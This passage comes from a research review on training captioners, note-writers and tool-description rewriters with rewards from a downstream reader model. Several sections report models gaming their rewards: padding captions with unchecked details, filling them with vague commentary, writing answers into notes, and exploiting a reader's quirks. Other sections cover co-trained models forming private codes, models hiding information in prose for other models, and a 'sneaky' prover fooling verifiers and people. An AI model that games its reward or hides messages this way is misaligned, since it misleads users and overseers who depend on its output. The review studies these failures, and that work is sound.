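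| 3 times | 313 | 75.9 | 54.0 | −62.7 |
| 4 times | 322 | 75.9 | 55.4 | −54.0 |
| 5 times | 355 | 75.5 | 54.8 | −72.0 |
| 6 times | 280 | 75.8 | 54.5 | −36.7 |

Raising the length limit beyond twice the reference length hardly changed the CaptionQA score and added two or three points to DCScore, but the CapArena preference score dropped sharply. The drop follows the captions' actual length more closely than the limit. Across the six runs, CapArena scores fall as the captions get longer, with a single swap in the order. The scores are noisy, as what appears to be the same configuration gets −12.0 in one of the paper's experiments and −19.0 in another, but the drops beyond twice the reference length are larger than that gap.

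Every run in this series kept the language reward, so a loose length limit alone can cause much of the damage, even when a judge rates fluency.

### Why unasked errors cost so little

The reward itself explains most of this behaviour. As with the API guide, stating an uncertain detail raises the expected score whenever the detail is more likely to be true than the reader is to answer correctly without it. CapRL's filter against leakage lowers that threshold by keeping only questions that a model fails when it cannot see the picture. Since each question has four options, the reader's chance of answering correctly without the detail should be about a quarter or less.

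Padding lowers the score only if it confuses the reader or exceeds the maximum length, so a model can gain by including even details that questions rarely cover. The score doesn't directly measure brevity or accuracy about unasked details, which makes both unmeasured duties in Holmström and Milgrom's sense.

Ye and colleagues give an example of this. A human annotator describes a stone statue with a bird on its head and a stone hand reaching towards the bird. In CapRL-3B's caption, the hand wears gloves and probably belongs to a gardener, a brown spot on the statue is "likely a birthmark", and the dark specks on its arm are "possibly ants or insects". A reader with this caption could still answer a question about where the bird is sitting. Ye and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common such errors are.

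The reward does penalize errors about details that a question covers, because a false statement misleads the reader and the caption scores lower than captions that state the detail correctly. Accuracy could therefore improve on the kinds of detail that questions often cover and get worse on other kinds.

Measurements of hallucination, meaning statements that the picture does not support, are mixed. Tang and colleagues had a model check individual claims and found that CapRL-3B's average correctness was 66.9, slightly below its starting model's 67.8, and that it was lower on seven of nine image collections. They also report that correctness fell markedly late in a training run while the reward kept rising, which they attribute to invented details that the questions did not cover. In *CapRL++* (June 2026), which extends the method to video, Xing and colleagues found that factuality rose slightly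 on a different test of image captions, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7.

In both results, each caption makes far more claims, but roughly the same share of them is true as before. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a caption that once made 20 claims now makes 60. At the factuality levels that Xing and colleagues report, false claims would rise from about 4 to about 12. The extra errors are a problem for someone who needs a caption free of errors, though not for a model that looks up one fact at a time.

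The trade-off is clearer for video. Training raised recall, the share of the reference's content that a caption contains, from 33.4% to 45.4% on one benchmark, but precision, the share of the caption's content that the reference supports, fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. Precision fell by about ten points on two other measures. Xing and colleagues acknowledge occasional hallucinations but point out that a dense caption also contains true details missing from the reference, and this kind of scoring cannot fully distinguish those details from hallucinations.

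Rewarding only correctness causes the opposite problem. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) considers a reward that decreases as a larger share of the objects mentioned are absent from the picture. A captioner can increase this reward by mentioning fewer objects. Something similar happened in BalCapRL when Ye and colleagues removed the minimum length. The average caption length fell to 80, compared with 131 for the starting model, and DCScore dropped to 39.4.

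### The changes in CapRL++

Xing and colleagues brought back a length term in *CapRL++*. For a caption of $\ell$ tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, it is

$$R_{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell\le 2048\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{\ell-2048}{1024} & \text{if } 2048<\ell\le 3072\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } \ell>3072.\end{cases}$$

The total reward is the reader's accuracy plus this length term, multiplied by a weight, and, for video, a term for properly ordered timestamps. Without the length term, more than 30% of the responses in a training run grew so long that the system cut them off. With it, lengths stabilized, the shorter captions did about as well on video benchmarks, and generation during training ran about 9% faster.

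This penalty stops runaway growth but not the ordinary verbosity that Ye and colleagues measured. Image captions three times as long as the starting model's are still far below 2,048 tokens, so the penalty would not apply to them. BalCapRL's limit is much tighter because it depends on a reference caption for each picture, and CapRL++ doesn't use reference captions.

CapRL++ also changes which models write the questions. CapRL used only one, whose tendencies determined what counted as important in a picture. CapRL++ uses both Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B and Gemini-3-Flash, on about 100,000 images and 20,000 videos. Some evidence suggests that variety helps. Tang and colleagues drew questions from four models and discarded those that added little diversity. A captioner trained on the remaining questions averaged 45.9 on four Prism benchmarks, compared with 44.1 after training on questions written by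 one model in CapRL's manner and 43.3 before training.

The reader, a language model, tends to favour certain answer positions, which also distorts the reward. With only one draw per caption, the position of the correct option can decide which caption wins. Xing and colleagues compared captioners trained with different numbers of draws, reshuffling the options for each draw. Going from one draw to four raised the average score from 47.3 to 48.4 for images and from 43.9 to 46.0 for video. Eight draws did no better than four, but they chose eight to keep the reward steady.

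The video experiments show how closely a captioner's output follows the questions used to train it. Many of the questions ask when something happens, and training made the captions much better at conveying times. On a benchmark for locating events in a video, a reader scored 21.4 with the trained captions, up from 10.4 with the starting model's. This is a real improvement for users who need to know when events happen.

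Xing and colleagues also reversed the method to train image generators. A language model turns a text prompt into multiple-choice questions, the generator draws a picture from the prompt, and a model given the picture but not the prompt answers the questions. The answering model's accuracy is the generator's reward. Training raised FLUX.1-dev's overall score on UniGenBench, a test of how well pictures follow their prompts, from 59.9 to 71.8. The largest gains were in rendering written words and in prompts that need some reasoning. The newer FLUX2 Klein 9B started at 78.6 and gained only 2.3 points. The training prompts were expanded versions of UniGenBench's own prompts, so these scores are weak evidence of how the generators would handle other kinds of prompt.

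### Checking the claims as well as the answers

The CCCaption method keeps the reader's questions but adds a separate reward for correctness. It breaks the caption into at most five short statements, and a model that can see the picture rates how well the picture supports each one, from 0 to 1. If $R_{\text{comp}}$ is the reader's accuracy and $R_{\text{corr}}$ the average rating, the reward is

$$0.05\,R_{\text{comp}}+0.95\,R_{\text{corr}}.$$

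Tang and colleagues explain that the weights are so unequal because hallucinations are rare. Most statements are true, so the ratings differ little between captions and would have almost no influence if weighted equally.

They also trained captioners on each reward alone. The table shows the results on pictures that contain text (OCRBench) and on charts (ChartQA).

| Training reward | Text: reader's accuracy | Text: correctness | Charts: reader's accuracy | Charts: correctness |
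|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2 | 82.3 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Questions only | 47.9 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 68.1 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

On pictures with text, rewarding only correctness lowered reader accuracy by almost ten points, as expected if the captioner avoids mistakes by leaving things out. The other results fit the theory less well. On charts, rewarding only the reader's answers also improved correctness, perhaps because chart questions are about the numbers that a caption is likely to get wrong. On pictures with text, the same reward did not improve even reader accuracy. Combining the rewards gave the best reader accuracy on both collections, but across all nine collections in the hallucination test it raised correctness only from 70.2 to 70.6.

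Another weakness is that the checker is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model the captioner started from. Both may misread a picture in the same way, and the captioner would then be rewarded for the mistake.

A captioner can also game a correctness reward by making vague statements. BalCapRL counts a claim as correct only if it concerns something a person could point to. When Ye and colleagues removed that rule, the captioner filled its descriptions with commentary. Given a picture of three stone blocks, it wrote about balance, harmony and the enduring beauty of nature, which a judge can't easily call false. Its CaptionQA score fell to 63.5, below the untrained model's 70.0, and its CapArena score fell to −85.7. A reward based on a reader's answers would not favor this commentary, because it doesn't help the reader answer questions about the picture.

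RubiCap replaces the questions with a list of criteria for each picture. Five image-reading models describe it, and a detail counts as established if at least three of them mention it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the student's caption with this consensus and writes a pass-or-fail criterion for each fault, such as whether the caption mentions the words "24 CARROT CAKE" on a cake. Minor faults have a weight of 1, important ones 2 and critical ones 3. Invented objects count as critical. With $w_m$ for the weight of criterion $m$ and $y_m$ equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward is

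$$G=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,y_m}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

The weights let the reward penalize a false main subject more than a missing background object, which a simple count of right answers cannot do. But the list of criteria is still finite, and the model that applies them receives only text, so an invented detail that no criterion mentions does not lower the score here either. The criteria also depend on agreement among several models, so a correct detail that only one of them detected earns no credit.

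Huang and colleagues report that the seven-billion-parameter version of RubiCap won about 71% of comparisons with its untrained counterpart in one of their two settings. It also matched a 32-billion-parameter model on CaptionQA under strict length limits, where padding cannot help. In the test by Ye and colleagues, the smaller version kept its captions short, at an average of 149, but gained only 1.1 points on CaptionQA and 4.5 on CapArena, and its DCScore did not improve. RubiCap avoids CapRL's verbosity but misses most of CapRL's gain in usefulness.

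*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares captions claim by claim, which makes the choice between missing facts and hallucinations explicit. One version of its reward compares the caption with a reference, which leads to few missing facts and the longest captions. Another version checks only the captioner's own claims and steadily reduces hallucinations without a large increase in missing facts. A few false details may be acceptable in a search index but should not appear in a description for a blind user, so a developer can pick the version that suits the use.

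Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LineupRL*, trained a model to describe time series, such as a river's flow over several months. They argue that current models understand such data too poorly to write good questions about it. Instead of answering questions, their reader gets the caption and four series as plain numbers, and picks the series that the caption describes. It does this four times, with the true series in a different position each time, and the reward is the share of correct picks.

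Zhang and colleagues first made the wrong alternatives by shuffling or reversing the true series, but the reader found the original 72.5% of the time without any caption, against 25% by chance. They switched to other real series of the same length with a similar mean, spread, minimum and maximum. A caption then has to describe the shape in detail, and a false value can lead the reader to choose the wrong series. A detail shared by all four series still adds nothing to the reward, whether it is true or false. In the final comparison, with two readers not used in training, their captioner outperformed captioners trained by imitation or on other rewards.

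## Experiments that train models to write notes for another model

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. An agent that works on a program for hours, or a chatbot that talks to the same user for months, exceeds that limit and has to compress what it has seen into notes. Good notes have no answer key either, so developers reward the model that wrote them when the task later succeeds. This reward may come much later than a captioner's, and from a reader that has other sources of information, whereas a caption's reader has only the caption.

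### Summaries for a frozen reader

In the simplest case, a question-answering system searches Wikipedia for passages, and a small model condenses them before a larger model reads them. Cui, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, trained such a condenser, CORE, which they first released in August 2025. CORE has 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model has 14 billion and is frozen, meaning that training never changes it.

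The writer first learned to imitate summaries by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Cui and colleagues kept a summary as an example only if the reader did better with it than without it. Where the reader was right unaided and the summary misled it, they taught the writer to output nothing. Reinforcement learning followed. The writer produced several two-sentence summaries of the same five passages, the reader answered the question from each, and each summary earned

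$$r=\text{EM}+\alpha\,\text{F1},\qquad \text{F1}=\frac{2I}{P+R}.$$

EM is 1 if the reader's answer matches the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise. $P$ and $R$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens (roughly, words), and $I$ is the number of tokens they share. If the correct answer is "Barack Obama" and the reader answers "Obama", EM is 0 and F1 is 2/3. With $\alpha=0.3$ the reward is 0.2, against 1.3 for the full name. Without the partial credit, every summary for a hard question might score zero, and that question would provide no training signal.

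The table shows the reader's results on two collections of questions.

| Text given to the reader | Natural Questions: exact match | Natural Questions: word overlap | TriviaQA: exact match | TriviaQA: word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 31.0 | 53.2 | 60.0 |
| Five full passages | 38.0 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3's summary | 37.7 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 73.2 |
| CORE's summary | 41.0 | 50.4 | 65.6 | 72.6 |

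CORE's summaries average fewer than 50 tokens, while the passages average over 700, yet the reader model does slightly better with the summaries. On two other datasets, the summaries beat the full passages by 0.7 and 7.1 points. Training with imitation alone scored 34.2 on Natural Questions, and adding the reward raised the score by almost seven points.

Some of the gain may come from wording. On Natural Questions, CORE beats DeepSeek-V3 by 3.3 points on exact match but not on word overlap, and on TriviaQA its word overlap is slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3's. This would happen if the writer had learned to phrase facts the way the answer key does, for example "1969" instead of "July 1969". Such phrasing raises the exact-match score but makes little difference to a user.

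Unlike CapRL's captioner, CORE's writer sees the question, so it can work out the answer and put it in the summary. The score then measures how well the writer answers questions. This doesn't hurt users who just want an answer, but it makes CORE weak evidence that a task reward teaches a model to take good notes in general. Giving the reader only the writer's own answer would show how much the rest of the summary contributes.

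A model that played no part in training can also use CORE's summaries. Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from another model family, scored 40.7 on Natural Questions with the summaries and 37.7 with the full passages. A writer trained only on Natural Questions also did reasonably well on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several passages. The reader scored 32.2 with that writer's summaries, 33.7 with those of a writer trained on HotpotQA, and 33.0 with the full passages.

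### Right answers that the notes do not support

An agent that takes notes while it works usually has other material to answer from, such as the page it has just read. Rewarding only the final answer therefore also reinforces notes that contributed nothing to it. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

*AWM* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) addressed the problem for an agent that answers questions about long PDF documents. The agent searches for pages, looks at images of them, and after each search must record a finding of at most 40 words with its page number. It then answers the question. Zhou and colleagues give the question and the notes, without the pages, to a frozen text model and check whether it can answer too.

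In a test with 500 questions, the notes alone were often not enough to answer a question, even when the untrained agent had answered it correctly. When the agent received the correct pages, it answered 181 questions correctly, but the notes were not enough for 77 of them (42.5%). When it had to find the pages itself, the notes were not enough for 43 of its 172 correct answers (25%).

Many of the notes that fail this test probably still helped the agent in combination with something else it had. When Zhou and colleagues blanked the notes but left access to the pages unchanged, the share of correct final answers fell from 36.2% to 2.8%. With better notes, which GPT-4o wrote from the same pages, the share was 44.4%.

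Their training reward depends on both checks.

| | Notes alone suffice | Notes alone do not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 2 | 0 |
| Final answer wrong | −0.1 | −1 |

Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its question, so the effect of a zero reward changes as the agent improves. Suppose that, out of eight attempts, two succeed fully and earn 2 each, five fail completely and earn −1 each, and one gets the right answer with poor notes and earns 0. The average reward is $(4-5+0)/8=-0.125$, so training slightly reinforces the attempt with poor notes. Once five attempts succeed fully and two fail, the average is $(10-2+0)/8=1$, and training makes the same kind of attempt less likely.

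Zhou and colleagues compared this reward with two alternatives, using the same four-billion-parameter agent and 1,082 questions. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy of final answers | Accuracy from notes alone | Right answers with insufficient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a stronger model | 40.8 | 38.5 | 17.7 |
| Imitation, then reward for the answer | 43.2 | 42.5 | 19.9 |
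| Imitation, then reward for answer and notes | 45.4 | 44.5 | 17.2 |

Rewarding only the answer improved the notes on average, but it also raised the share of right answers that the notes could not support. The combined reward lowered that share to half a point below its level after imitation. Each percentage is based on fewer than about 500 right answers, so a difference of 2.7 points could easily be due to chance, although a similar difference appeared when the agent received the correct pages. On questions about tables, the share rose instead, from 15.2% to 23.9%.

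The agent knows the question, so it can also game the reward by writing its answer into the notes, which will then pass. Zhou and colleagues considered penalizing this but decided against it, because a legitimate finding often contains the answer. The reward also doesn't check the notes against the pages, so a correct guess recorded as a finding earns the full 2 points. The same model read the notes in training and in the tests, so the tests don't show how useful the notes would be to another reader.

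### Training only the writer

A chatbot's long-term memory is harder to write because nobody knows yet what the user will ask. In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, which Tencent released in October, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add and edit records in a store. When a question arrives, a search program retrieves some of the records, a frozen model answers from them, and another frozen model marks the answer. Fei and colleagues argue that if the answering model were also learning, accuracy could rise while the records stayed incomplete or cluttered.

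They split each conversation into passages of about ten exchanges and reward the notes on each passage separately. Eight attempts start from copies of the same store, and for passage $t$ each attempt scores

$$s_t=\text{recall}_t+2\,\text{later}_t-0.3\,\text{growth}_t.$$

1. The recall term is the average score on questions about that passage. Some of these are traps about things that did not deserve a record, such as the chatbot's routine encouragement. The correct response to a trap is that the store has no such record.
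2. The second term comes from questions that need facts from several passages. The judge notes which passages' facts the answer recovered and credits only those, so a good note does not lose reward because of a bad one elsewhere.
3. The growth term depends on how many tokens the store gains relative to the length of the passage. It is zero up to a lower limit and reaches 1 at an upper limit. If $x$ is how far the growth has moved between the two limits, from 0 to 1, the penalty is $(e^{3x}-1)/(e^3-1)$.

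This penalty is mild. Halfway between the limits, it is only 18% of its maximum. Even the maximum subtracts only 0.3, which a writer can offset by raising both recall scores by ten percentage points. Rewarding recall made CapRL's captions three times as long, and the same incentive remains here. The traps are a more direct deterrent, but they make up only 5% of the questions about single passages.

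Each passage has fewer than three recall questions on average, so most details go untested. The writer cannot see the questions, so it cannot tailor its notes to them, but, as with captions, false details that no question covers carry little penalty.

Fei and colleagues tested the trained writer in four memory systems, on six benchmarks each, and changed only the model that wrote the notes. The average score was 55.5 with the trained writer, 54.6 with Claude Opus 5, and 47.7 with the writer before training. In a memory system not used in training, the trained writer scored 56.9 and Claude Opus 5 scored 54.0. The lead over Claude may not be reliable, because it was at most 0.02 points in two of the four systems and the tests used a fifth of each benchmark.

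The improvement over the untrained model is much larger, but some of it may come from the first stage of training, in which a larger model guided the writer's output. Fei and colleagues did not test versions with parts of the method removed, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed, or whether the traps and the growth penalty were necessary.

The team describes a failure that the score would not have revealed. The store once failed to carry over from one stretch of conversation to the next, yet the rewards stayed above zero, presumably because many questions could be answered from the newest records alone. Before training, the team now reopens a saved store and checks for a known record.

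### Final-answer rewards and task-specific rewards

Both projects check the notes separately as well as the final answer. In *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same information from the final answer alone. In their system, TreeMem, a builder extracts facts from a long conversation, a summarizer condenses them, and a responder answers a question using the facts and the summary.

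During training, each builder output leads to several summaries, and each summary leads to several answers. A step's credit is the average reward of the answers that follow from it. Suppose a builder output leads to two summaries with two answers each. If both answers from the first summary are right but only one from the second is, the summaries get credits of 1 and 0.5, and the builder output gets 0.75.

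Mao and colleagues compared this with rewarding all three models for the final answer, and with hand-designed rewards for each model's own job, such as rewarding the builder for how much of the relevant evidence it kept. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three conversation lengths, with Qwen models in all roles.

| Training reward | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
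|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Final answer | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Task-specific | 57 | 65 | 61 |
| Final answer and task-specific | 62 | 65 | 63 |
| Credit from the tree | 69 | 75 | 71 |

The hand-designed rewards did about as well as rewarding only the final answer, and slightly worse with Llama models. Combining the two helped little. So in this system, a better estimate of which step had contributed helped more than a more detailed definition of good notes. But other hand-designed rewards might have done better, and the tree also generates more answers per training example, which could explain some of its advantage.

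TreeMem also limits length, by penalizing the ratio of the notes' length to the conversation's. But the published formula adds this ratio to the builder's credit, which would reward copying the whole conversation. This is probably a misprint, since the trained system produced shorter notes than the versions trained on the other rewards.

### When the writer and the reader learn together

TreeMem trains the responder along with the two models that write the notes, so the gains may come partly from the responder getting better at reading notes. To separate this effect from improvements in the notes, an evaluator could give the trained writers' notes to an untrained responder, and the untrained writers' notes to the trained responder. An improvement in the first test would have to come from the notes.

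The question is harder to settle when the same model writes and reads the notes. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained an agent that saves notes in ordinary files before its context is cleared and reads them afterwards. The only reward was success at shopping, coding, research and machine-learning tasks. The average success rate rose from 17.4% to 54.4%.

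Luo and colleagues tested whether the notes mattered by tampering with them the first time the context was cleared. Blanking the files lowered success by 14.1 points. Replacing their contents with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points, so the contents of the notes mattered. Both losses are far smaller than the 37 points that training added, which suggests that the agent mostly got better at the tasks themselves. The comparison is rough, though, because the agent could write fresh notes after the tampering.

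Joint training can also lead the writer and reader to develop private conventions. If the writer marks finished steps with an odd symbol and the reader learns what it means, both keep scoring well, but the notes become useless to a person or a different model. A frozen reader limits this, because the writer can use only conventions that the reader already understands. The writer can still exploit that reader's quirks, so it is valuable to test the notes with an unfamiliar reader, as Cui and colleagues did with Llama.

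In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela chained two translation models that had learned from human translations. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. When further training rewarded only the final German, the German improved but the English deteriorated, because the reward did not require it to remain good English.

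A second reward for English that a language model scored as probable helped keep the grammar intact, but a fluent sentence can still mean the wrong thing. The best results came from also requiring the English to match a picture of the scene. Today's note-writing models start out much better at language, and developers often penalize them for moving far from their starting point, so drift may be slower. But the incentive to drift is the same whenever the reward depends only on what the partner does.

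Researchers have shown that language models can hide information in ordinary-looking prose for another model to recover.

### Notes for a model to train on

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model trains on the notes, then answers questions about the passage without access to the passage or the notes. The copy's accuracy is the score for the notes.

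For each passage, the model writes several sets of notes. The model then learns from the sets that produce the most accurate copies of the model, and the process repeats. The untrained model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while adding its own first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of SEAL, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% that the same model reached with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1.

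As in Pruthi and colleagues' test of explanations, the result cannot be due to the model simply having the answer available during the test. But the notes can still contain answers to likely questions, and a model that memorizes those answers will score well even if it cannot use the passage's content in other ways.

The method is slow because scoring each set of notes requires a training run, which takes 30 to 45 seconds even for a short passage. Zweiger and colleagues also found that when a model trains on one passage after another, it gradually forgets the earlier ones. A score based only on the newest passage does not measure this forgetting.

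### Writing for a weaker reader

Text written for a weak model might also be easier for people to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using worked solutions to grade-school math problems. A model called the prover writes a solution, and a much smaller model called the verifier estimates whether the solution is right.

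OpenAI first trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

The alternative was a game played in rounds.

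1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and both models restart from their original state.

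Both models learn here, so they could develop a private code. The sneaky role works against this because the sneaky prover can copy any signal that merely looks convincing. Restarting the models in each round may also help.

Over the rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the untrained prover's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. Training for correct answers alone, by contrast, had made solutions harder to check.

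*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the one trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover stayed weak. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor settings might explain both failures.

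People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds, so learning to fool a small model seemed to make it better at fooling people too. This was a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. In another pilot, the solutions of a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, not for being correct, did not become significantly easier for people to judge. The method also needs problems with known answers, and the experiment used only one set of fairly easy problems. Judging a solution correctly within 45 seconds is also a narrow test of how well someone understands it.

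Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could rewrite the first one's solutions, so that the first would only need to be correct. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correct answers, freeze it, and then train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong, but loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing.

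The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own run of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%, a much larger loss than in the 2024 experiment. They acknowledge that their version did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

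## Trials of documentation, tool descriptions and skills with and without the artifact

Documentation has to serve many readers on tasks its writer did not foresee, whereas a model's working notes usually serve one reader on one job. Evaluators test documentation by measuring its uplift, the difference in an agent's success on the same tasks with and without the document. As in the explanation studies, uplift depends on what the reader already knows or can find out without the document.

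### Tool descriptions

An agent that can call outside programs, or tools, gets a short description of what each tool does and which arguments it accepts. Developers tend to write these descriptions for other programmers, who can guess what a vague line means or try a call to find out. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model try the calls in advance.

1. The model calls the tool with different arguments, reads the outputs and error messages, and continues until it has found calls that work.
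2. For each working call, it writes a question that the call answers. The method prefers clear questions that the agent gets wrong with the original description, since these leave the most room for improvement.
3. The model rewrites the description in light of the agent's mistakes, tests several versions on the questions from step 2, and keeps the best.

This downstream score needs no human-written answers, because the answers come from the tool's own output. In one case, a description listed "start_date" and "end_date" as required parameters, but the correct names were "from" and "to", and neither was required. Failed calls exposed the error, and the final description had the correct names.

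Fang and colleagues tested their method on new questions about the same tools. Across three models and two benchmarks, the rewritten descriptions alone raised success by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The full method, which also shows the agent some of the practice questions with their answers, raised it by 3.7 to 7.0 points, which means that much of the improvement comes from the examples. The method helped most when the documentation was poor. When the researchers deleted about half of the parameter descriptions, GPT-3.5's score on one benchmark fell from 87.0 to 77.8, and the full method brought it back to 87.3.

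In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a tool description matter. They found 17 kinds of information in the descriptions from 14 collections of tools, and only the tool's name and purpose appeared in all 14. They then added or removed one kind at a time and measured success on a benchmark of office tasks. Success changed by 6.3 points on average, but for 12 of the 17 kinds the direction of the change differed between GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For example, removing the label that marks a parameter as optional lowered success for the first two models and raised it by 7.5 points for Claude. Many of the effects are only a few points, so some of these reversals may be noise, but they give little support to the idea of a single best format.

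DocsChisel optimizes tool descriptions for one particular agent. It runs the agent on half of the available questions, has a model diagnose each failure, and adds, removes or rewrites information accordingly. After up to five rounds, it keeps the version that does best on a small validation set. On 829 held-out questions, the agents' success rate rose by an average of 95.9% in relative terms, almost doubling. Relative gains look especially large where the original success rate was low, as it was in several of the nine subject areas. The test also used the same tools and agent that DocsChisel had optimized for.

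Results depended heavily on which model optimized the descriptions. In one area, GPT-4o completed 56% of the tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 had optimized the descriptions for it, but only 21% when it had optimized them itself.

### Rewriting descriptions of new tools

Both methods have to run every new tool many times, which takes DocsChisel about 13 minutes per tool. Running a tool may also be unsafe if a call changes something in the real world. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to rewrite descriptions without calling the tools. They first prepared good descriptions of 991 tools by applying general guidelines and then adding rules drawn from an agent's failures. The model learned to produce these descriptions from the originals. Early training examples usually also included a summary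 of how agents had performed with the tool. Later examples mostly omitted the summary, so the model had to predict the likely mistakes.

Guo and colleagues tested this model only on tools that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of requests that GPT-4.1 completed with each set of descriptions.

| Test | Original | Rewritten by guidelines alone | Rewritten by the trained model |
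|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5 | 41.5 | 44.6 |
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| Film database | 49.5 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Spotify | 34.9 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

The last two rows come from a separate benchmark, so the improvement carries over to tools from another source. Much of the improvement needs no training. The guidelines account for 8 of the 11 points gained on multi-step requests, and they do slightly better than the trained model on single-step requests. Training contributed most on the film database. The trained model's descriptions also helped agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where current models already do well, but the reported gains are at most about 2.4 points.

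The trained model infers restrictions it has not checked. The original description of a service that rates how walkable an address is was just "Get Walk Score", and its list of permitted formats came from an unrelated film service. The rewritten version gives a valid range for latitude and longitude, which is safe to infer, but also states that two options accept only the exact text "1". Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent such limits and that they did not measure how often it does. As with the false statements in the API guide, an invented limit lowers the score only if a test question needs the value it forbids.

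### Scoring a description by rebuilding the code

Coding agents often work on projects too large to read in full. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) wanted descriptions that could stand in for the code an agent doesn't read. They scored each description by whether a model could rebuild the code from it.

1. A model reads a source file, without the tests for it, and describes the file in ordinary language.
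2. A separate run of the same model gets the description, the surrounding project with the file removed, and a list of the names that the new file must provide. It writes the file again without seeing the original.
3. The evaluators run the original tests on the new file. The share that passes is the description's fidelity.

The second run is the reader here, and the tests are the question pool. A description that copied the code word for word would get a perfect score, so Arman and Molybog also measure how long each description is compared with the code:

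$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{tokens in the description}}{\text{tokens in the code}}$$

A verbatim copy has a density of about 1. Measuring density reveals copying but does not prevent it, because density does not affect fidelity. In the first experiment, three descriptions were longer than the code they described. One of these, with a density of 1.57, described a 48-line file, the only file the model rebuilt perfectly every time.

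That experiment used eleven files from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, with three runs per file. The average fidelity was 0.32, and four files failed every test in every run. Large files often failed completely because a single mistake, such as importing a name that does not exist, stopped all the tests from starting. Arman and Molybog also tried two open-weight models, and both scored zero on every file because they invented imports. A low score can therefore result from a poor description or from a weak model reading it.

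Density and fidelity correlated at 0.88 across the eleven files. Arman and Molybog conclude that descriptions fail when they compress a large file too much. File size may explain part of the correlation, because the smaller files tended to have denser descriptions and are probably easier to rebuild. One file of 1,376 lines reached a fidelity of 0.67 at a density of only 0.56, so a description can sometimes be both compact and fairly complete.

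Smaller experiments varied length and completeness separately, and found that missing facts matter far more than extra words when the reader has to look up configuration values that appear only in the description. The reader did equally well with 38 words and with 664 words that contained the same five facts. When the description contained only one or three of the facts, it recovered exactly those. In a harder version with many similar setting names, a short description scored full marks while a long one at first scored zero, because the long one explained each setting without giving its exact name. Once the names were added, the long description also scored full marks, even though they were surrounded by filler text.

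### Optimizing the description and withholding the source

Arman and Molybog then used fidelity to improve the instructions given to the describing model. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeatedly rewrote these instructions, and the system kept each version that raised

$$J=\text{average fidelity}-0.1\times\frac{\text{average words per description}}{300}.$$

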